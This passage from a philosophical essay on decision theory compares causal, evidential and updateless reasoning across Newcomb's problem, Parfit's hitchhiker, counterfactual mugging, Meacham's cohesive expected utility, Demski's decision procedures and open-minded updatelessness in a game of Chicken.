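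For example, suppose smoking is better for 60% of people and abstaining is better for the other 40%. Everyone gets 1 from the better act and 0 from the worse one. Under CDT everyone smokes, and the average is 0.6. Under the personal theory each agent chooses the act that is better for it, so the average is 1. But the first assumption makes the third theorem less impressive, because it requires followers of the personal theory to know exactly what each act would bring them. It is hard to see how anything could outperform an agent with that knowledge if only acts matter.

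In Newcomb's problem, the second assumption fails. The theory influences the prediction, and the prediction determines whether the million is there. With x for the sure prize and z for the large one, the average utility is

E(U(d)) = x · P(two-boxing under d) + z · (1 − P(predicted to two-box under d)).

CDT and the personal theory both recommend two-boxing, while EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the increase in the chance of a two-boxing prediction when everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. The average payoff under CDT is then higher by x − zΔ, so CDT does better only if Δ is less than x/z. With Nozick's prizes of x = 1,000 dollars and z = 1,000,000 dollars, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor is 99% accurate whichever theory people follow, Δ is 0.98, and people average 11,000 dollars under CDT and 990,000 dollars under EDT.

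So the ranking doesn't generally hold. The paper acknowledges that its third theorem no longer applies, and the proof of the second relies on the same assumption, so CDT's guarantee against EDT no longer holds either. The paper also assumes that any two theories recommending the same act to everyone lead to the same predictions, so the personal theory also averages 11,000. The old ranking holds only when the theory's effect on the prediction is too small to outweigh the sure $1,000.

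The paper doesn't include updateless CDT in its comparison, but in Newcomb's problem the theory's formula is nearly the same as the policymaker's. A population of updateless causal agents would one-box and, under the paper's assumption about predictions, would also average 990,000.

The paper also allows theories that recommend two-boxing with some probability p. Let q(p) be the chance that the predictor then forecasts two-boxing. If neither definite act is best, the paper recommends the p at which the slope of q equals x/z. This is correct if q gets steeper as p grows, but if q gets flatter, the equation gives the worst p, much as the flat point at 0.36 did for Dorothea.

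Its treatment of EDT also runs into the problem of zero probabilities. The first assumption requires evidential agents to have correct beliefs about the average utility of people who perform each act. But if everyone followed EDT, the first theorem implies that everyone would perform the same act, so nobody would perform the other act and it would have no average utility. The paper notes a "touch of circularity" here and replies that the agent's beliefs come first and cause the act, after which the facts may turn out to match. That explains how the beliefs could be right about the act everyone performs, but they can be right about the other act only if some people perform it. The causal expectation E(U(a)), by contrast, is defined even if nobody performs a.

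## Whether the best strategy settles what to do after observing

An agent can use its prior to find the strategy with the highest expected utility and still wonder, after making an observation, whether to follow that strategy. An agent that updates compares its options again using what it now knows, while an updateless agent performs the act that the best strategy prescribes. The two usually choose the same act, and the formula for a strategy's expected utility shows when they must.

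### When updating first makes no difference

With a strategy variable S, the value of a strategy s is

EU(s) = Σₒ P(o | do(S = s)) · E[U | o, do(S = s)].

Suppose that for each observation o, both factors depend only on s(o), the act prescribed there. Now change what the strategy prescribes after one observation and leave its other entries alone. The other observations keep their probabilities, and all the probabilities still have to sum to one, so this observation keeps its probability too. The first factor therefore can't depend on the strategy at all. Writing V(o, a) for the utility expected after o when the strategy prescribes a there, we get

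EU(s) = Σₒ P(o) · V(o, s(o)).

As with rule replacement, the agent can then find the best act for each observation separately, and an agent that observed o before comparing the strategies would find the same one. (An observation with probability zero adds nothing to the sum, so the best strategy leaves the act there open.)

The umbrella problem meets this condition. For ordinary CDT to agree as well, the strategy must affect utility only through the act, because ordinary CDT intervenes on the act. Newcomb's original problem doesn't meet this second condition, because the strategy affects the prediction, which the act can't change.

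The sum fails to separate in two kinds of case. In one, the strategy affects which observation occurs, as in transparent Newcomb and Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. In the latter, a driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and will take it home only if he expects it to pay him on arrival. If the rescue is worth 1,000, the payment costs 100, and the driver judges correctly with probability 0.99, then the strategy of paying is worth 0.99 × 900 = 891 and the strategy of refusing is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Once the agent is home, though, it ends up with 900 if it pays and 1,000 if it refuses.

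In the other kind of case, every observation keeps its probability, but what the strategy prescribes after one observation affects what happens after another.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posed the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A trustworthy and accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent 10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains all this before asking for the money.

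| Strategy on tails | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value from the prior | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 | −100 |
| refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin is fair whatever the agent's strategy is, so P(o) is fixed, but the separation fails because the reward after heads depends on the strategy's entry for tails. If the predictor is right with probability α about either kind of agent, paying is worth 5,000α − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − α). Paying is therefore better from the prior whenever α is above 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance.

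An updateless causal agent gets these values only if its model has an arrow from the strategy to the reward. Without that arrow, rule replacement changes only what the agent does on tails. If r is the prior probability that the predictor expects payment, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000r, so the agent refuses.

With advance notice, a causal agent could, for example, sign a contract to lose 1,000 if it refused to pay the predictor, which would make paying 100 the better act after tails. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the agent hears of the game only after the toss. The agent will also never meet the predictor again, so it can't gain a useful reputation by paying.

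### Choosing a strategy after looking

An agent that intervenes on S but conditions on what it has seen takes both boxes in transparent Newcomb. It also refuses to pay the mugger, and separating the term for tails from the rest of the sum shows why:

EU(s) = P(tails | do(S = s)) · E[U | tails, do(S = s)] + the terms for other observations.

Conditioning on tails leaves only the middle expression, E[U | tails, do(S = s)]. The 10,000 was in the other terms, so the agent compares −100 with 0 and refuses. For the hitchhiker, the benefit was in the first factor, the probability of getting home. Conditioning on being home sets that factor to one for both strategies, so the agent compares 900 with 1,000. Conditioning removes any influence a strategy has through what the agent has observed, but the agent still one-boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, where the strategy works through a prediction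 it hasn't observed.

Barnett considers both ways of modelling the mugging, with stakes of $5 and $1,000,000. Fixing the coin at tails makes the agent refuse to pay. Treating it as an even chance makes the strategy of paying worth $499,997.50 in expectation. Barnett chooses the even chance, on the principle that the agent should ignore what it has learned about events between the strategy variable and the act.

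A swindler could toss a coin until it landed tails and then ask for money, but Barnett rightly replies that this is a different problem. If the swindler never pays out on heads, the strategy of paying has no compensating benefit, so the agent refuses.

The principle has an odd consequence if the coin landed before anyone wrote the agent's code. The toss then doesn't come between the strategy variable and the act, so the principle gives the agent no reason to ignore the result. An agent that has seen tails would therefore refuse, even though the payoffs and the predictor's method are unchanged.

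### Acts the agent would have bound itself to

One argument for carrying out the best strategy begins with an agent that can't bind itself. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a puzzle from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. Each piece's utility to her equals its size, and the first has size 1/2. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units of utility.

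Whatever Eve does with the other pieces, taking this one adds to her total and makes no difference to whether the number taken is infinite. She therefore takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. She can't avoid this by working backwards, because there is no last piece to start from. A strategy of taking the first hundred pieces would have given her almost 1. (No strategy is strictly best here, since taking one more piece always helps, so Meacham allows any strategy close enough to the upper limit.)

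Arntzenius and his co-authors don't blame decision theory for Eve's loss. They say that she needed the ability to bind herself to a plan. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and her success there doesn't excuse bad advice in the original one. He proposes a rule that prescribes the acts an agent would have bound itself to, whether or not it ever could. The rule ranks strategies by what he calls cohesive expected utility:

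CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w, ic stands for the agent's initial probabilities and iu for its initial utilities. A strategy here assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, and Meacham counts the agent's current beliefs as part of the problem. What the agent has learned therefore still helps to determine its act, though it doesn't affect the ranking of strategies. The colon is a deliberate gap. Filling it with conditional probability gives an evidential theory, and filling it with a causal supposition gives a form of updateless CDT.

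Meacham also draws on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's test of whether a decision rule would recommend itself. Meacham applies it to agents that expect to update by conditioning, keep the same utilities and follow their rule. From the prior, ordinary CDT ranks Eve's finite strategies far above the behaviour of a causal decision theorist, so it recommends acting like someone who doesn't follow CDT.

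The philosopher David Gauthier had already defended keeping to a plan even when its acts, judged one at a time, no longer look best. In the hitchhiker case, an agent that will go back on its word at home can't give the driver a reliable assurance in the desert, so an agent that keeps to its plan can get help that others can't. According to Meacham, Gauthier's proposal, unlike his own, requires the agent to have committed itself to the plan earlier. The difference matters in counterfactual mugging, where Nesov's agent had no chance to commit to anything. Under the evidential version of Meacham's rule, the agent should still pay, provided that its initial probabilities treat the coin as fair and the predictor as accurate. Under the causal version, it should pay only if the strategy also influences the prediction.

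Barnett agrees that the agent should pay but sees "no compelling argument" for it in this case, and looks to the hitchhiker problem for support. That support is limited, because an agent with the strategy of paying the driver almost always gets home, so the agent that pays has benefited from the strategy. In the mugging, an agent that pays after tails gets nothing.

A symmetrical version of the mugging is a better argument for the strategy. The predictor asks for 100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays 10,000 if the agent would have paid on the opposite result. An agent that updates treats the reward as already settled by what it would have done on the opposite result, so it keeps its 100 and gains nothing either way. The updateless agent pays in both cases and ends with 9,900 however the coin lands, so it isn't accepting a loss in the actual world for a gain in one that didn't happen.

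The strategy view can also be taken too far. Barnett applies it to a case that Parfit took from Thomas Schelling. An armed robber wants gold from a safe and may kill the witnesses, who could report his car's number plate. The householder takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work and the robber has less to fear from him. Barnett holds that the householder should not report the plate even if the robber somehow leaves without the householder having taken the drug. But the robber can't read strategies and responds only to the drug. What the householder's strategy prescribes after the robber leaves in that case affects nothing else, so its term in the expected utility can be maximized separately, and the best strategy is to report the plate.

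### A different question

Someone who refuses to pay the mugger can accept every number in the table. The 4,950 includes 5,000 from a world where the coin landed heads, and the agent knows it isn't in that world. Although the predictor has been honest, nothing the agent does now will bring anyone 10,000. On this view, committing to pay would have been right before the toss, but the agent should now refuse.

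One version of this objection is that a strategy isn't among the agent's options when it acts. Joyce argues this in defending two-boxing. Mullen (2018) argues in a philosophy thesis that an agent's options are its decisions. If so, an agent facing the mugger can decide to pay or refuse, but it can't choose to have been a different sort of agent all along.

Barnett replies that a strategy is a collection of problems paired with acts, so an agent free to choose its act in each problem is free to choose among strategies. The reply is stronger in the mugging than Barnett makes it, because the two strategies differ only in the act they pair with tails, and that act is what the agent is deciding. The objector must therefore argue instead that a decision made after tails should get no credit for what the same disposition would have earned after heads.

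William MacAskill and others have held that the two sides are answering different questions, one about which strategy is best and the other about which act is best. If so, both answers can be correct. Parfit's householder is a similar case. It can be rational for him to take a drug that makes him act irrationally, but the benefit of taking the drug doesn't make his later acts rational.

Meacham replies to the demand that an agent should do what is reasonable by its current beliefs. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way, the demand assumes the theory in dispute. If it means following his rule, the agent already does what is reasonable. He adds that we should judge a decision theory by whether it prescribes the acts that seem right in particular cases. That standard supports his rule in Eve's case, but much less in the mugging, where refusing seems right to many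 people.

He also admits that his rule has unwelcome results of its own. An alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking, but expects to drink if she goes, should stay at home. Under his rule she should go, because going and not drinking is the best strategy. As with the forgotten gym registration, the strategy's value is calculated as if the agent will follow it, and someone deciding what to do tonight may know that she won't.

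### What a decision problem has to include

Demski rejects the compromise that the two sides are asking different questions. He thinks it relies on too narrow a concept of a decision problem. He calls an agent's beliefs and available acts, taken together, a decision point, and he defines a decision procedure as a function from decision points to acts. He defines a decision problem as a process that takes any decision procedure as input. The process may call the procedure at several decision points, perhaps with some randomness, and it outputs a history of what happened and a utility.

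In counterfactual mugging, the process tosses a coin and determines whether the procedure would pay if told that the coin landed tails. If so, the procedure loses 100 on tails and gains 10,000 on heads. Procedures that pay average 4,950, and procedures that refuse average 0.

Demski wants the larger definition because a decision point alone isn't enough to show that a problem is badly described. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, agents who follow CDT all smoke, so the statistics they were given are wrong about them. He calls a decision problem calibrated for a procedure when the beliefs the problem supplies match what happens once the procedure is running, so the smoking lesion problem isn't calibrated for CDT. Transparent Newcomb is calibrated for every procedure. He argues that it is unfair to give a procedure false information and then fault its choice. David Lewis, by contrast,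 wanted decision theory to advise even agents that are mistaken about themselves.

Calibration comes in two strengths, and they favour different sides. The weaker kind lets a predictor consult the procedure about an observation that never occurs. The stronger kind requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate every time the process consults it, including inside the predictor's imagination. An agent told "tails" then can't be sure that the coin landed tails. If the predictor imagines the agent only on heads, half of these consultations come from heads, and paying is worth

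0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950.

The agent can now update on everything it knows and still pay. But this changes Nesov's problem, in which the agent knows the result. Demski leans towards the weaker kind because it covers more problems. Under the weaker kind, updateless reasoning finds the procedure that does best on average.

This argument persuades only someone who already agrees to judge procedures by their averages. A defender of updating can accept Demski's definition of a decision problem, agree that paying has the better average, and say that the average measures only strategies. The definition makes it harder to call an ill-described case a counterexample, but it doesn't show that an agent that knows the coin landed tails should care about the average.

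Demski has a second argument that addresses this gap. He suggests that many decisions count as one agent's decisions because they serve a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't put them in conflict. One sign of conflict is that some other procedure would be better as judged from every decision point. This is true in the symmetrical mugging, where the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails would both prefer that both pay, but not in the original mugging, where the agent that sees tails is better off refusing.

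He accepts that an agent might reasonably refuse in the original problem, because it might care only about utility in the real world and treat the result of the toss as part of finding out what it cares about. He describes this part of his view as unfinished. It implies that whether the agent should refuse depends on whether it cares about what happens under both results of the toss, which the payoffs alone don't determine.

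### Which prior

Demski also concedes an advantage to theories that update. They need only the decision point, whereas an updateless agent also needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't supply. Updateless reasoning identifies the best procedure for each calibrated problem, but no single procedure is best for all of them.

In the mugging, whether the best strategy pays depends on the prior. If the prior gives tails probability t, paying is worth 10,000(1 − t) − 100t, which is positive only when t is below 100/101, or about 0.990. Nesov asks readers to suppose that the coin is deterministic. A prior detailed enough to predict the toss would put t close to one, and an updateless agent with that prior would refuse to pay. So the instruction to ignore what you have observed is incomplete unless it also specifies how much the agent knew at the start.

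Meacham offers three readings of the initial probabilities. They could be the ones the agent started with, but he finds this arbitrary because nothing seems special about an agent's first beliefs. They could be the ones the agent ought to have with no evidence, which is the reading he prefers. Or they could be those of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Barnett objects that Meacham says little about why such beliefs should govern a choice made much later. Following Preston Greene, Barnett argues that the agent in Newcomb's problem should reason from an earlier time but doesn't have to give up all its evidence.

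The prior must also cover predictors that the agent never meets. A comment in a LessWrong discussion of *counterfactual mugging* describes an opposite predictor, No-mega, who gives 10,000 to anyone who would have refused the mugger and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose a box releases No-mega with probability p and the mugger otherwise. The strategy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and the strategy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent facing the mugger knows that the box didn't release No-mega, but an updateless agent must still use p to compare the strategies.

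Nesov's agent may never have thought of either predictor before the toss. *Open-minded updatelessness* addresses what an updateless agent should do when it learns of a possibility that its prior left out. A closed-minded agent keeps its old plan, while an open-minded agent works out what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start and then follows the strategy that is best by the revised prior. This differs from conditioning because the agent adds the possibility to its prior without counting its observations as evidence about that possibility.

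The main example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The other driver moves first, and Alice sees his move before making hers. A normal driver predicts her strategy and swerves if she would dare in reply to his daring. If she would swerve, he dares. A crazy driver dares regardless. Let Alice get 1 for daring when he swerves, −1 for swerving when he dares and −10 for a crash. If c is the prior probability that he is crazy, the strategy of always daring is worth

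(1 − c) · 1 + c · (−10) = 1 − 11c,

and the strategy of swerving when he dares is worth −1. Always daring is better if c is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

Alice has not thought of crazy drivers at first, so she plans always to dare. When she sees the other driver dare, the possibility occurs to her. If she decides that c should have been 0.3, she swerves, because −1 is better than −2.3. If she decides that it should have been 0.1, she keeps to her plan, because −0.1 is better than −1, and she crashes. A normal driver would have swerved against an Alice who always dares, so this one must be crazy. An agent that updated on this would swerve in both cases.

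Other agents can exploit open-mindedness. If Alice would settle on 0.3, a normal driver can make her think of crazy drivers by daring, and she then swerves and gets −1 instead of 1. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent can't always follow the best strategy by its revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. The post favours following the revised prior, because an Alice who had thought of crazy drivers from the start would have chosen to swerve too. A commenter replied that agents would then compete to change each other's priors by surprising each other with strange behaviour.

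The same commenter doubted that agents can cleanly separate the evidence they should set aside from the reasoning they should keep. Nesov's agent must separate them, because it hears about the game and the toss result in the same conversation. To pay, it must add the game to its prior and leave out the result. It must also decide how likely No-mega was, without counting the mugger's arrival as evidence.
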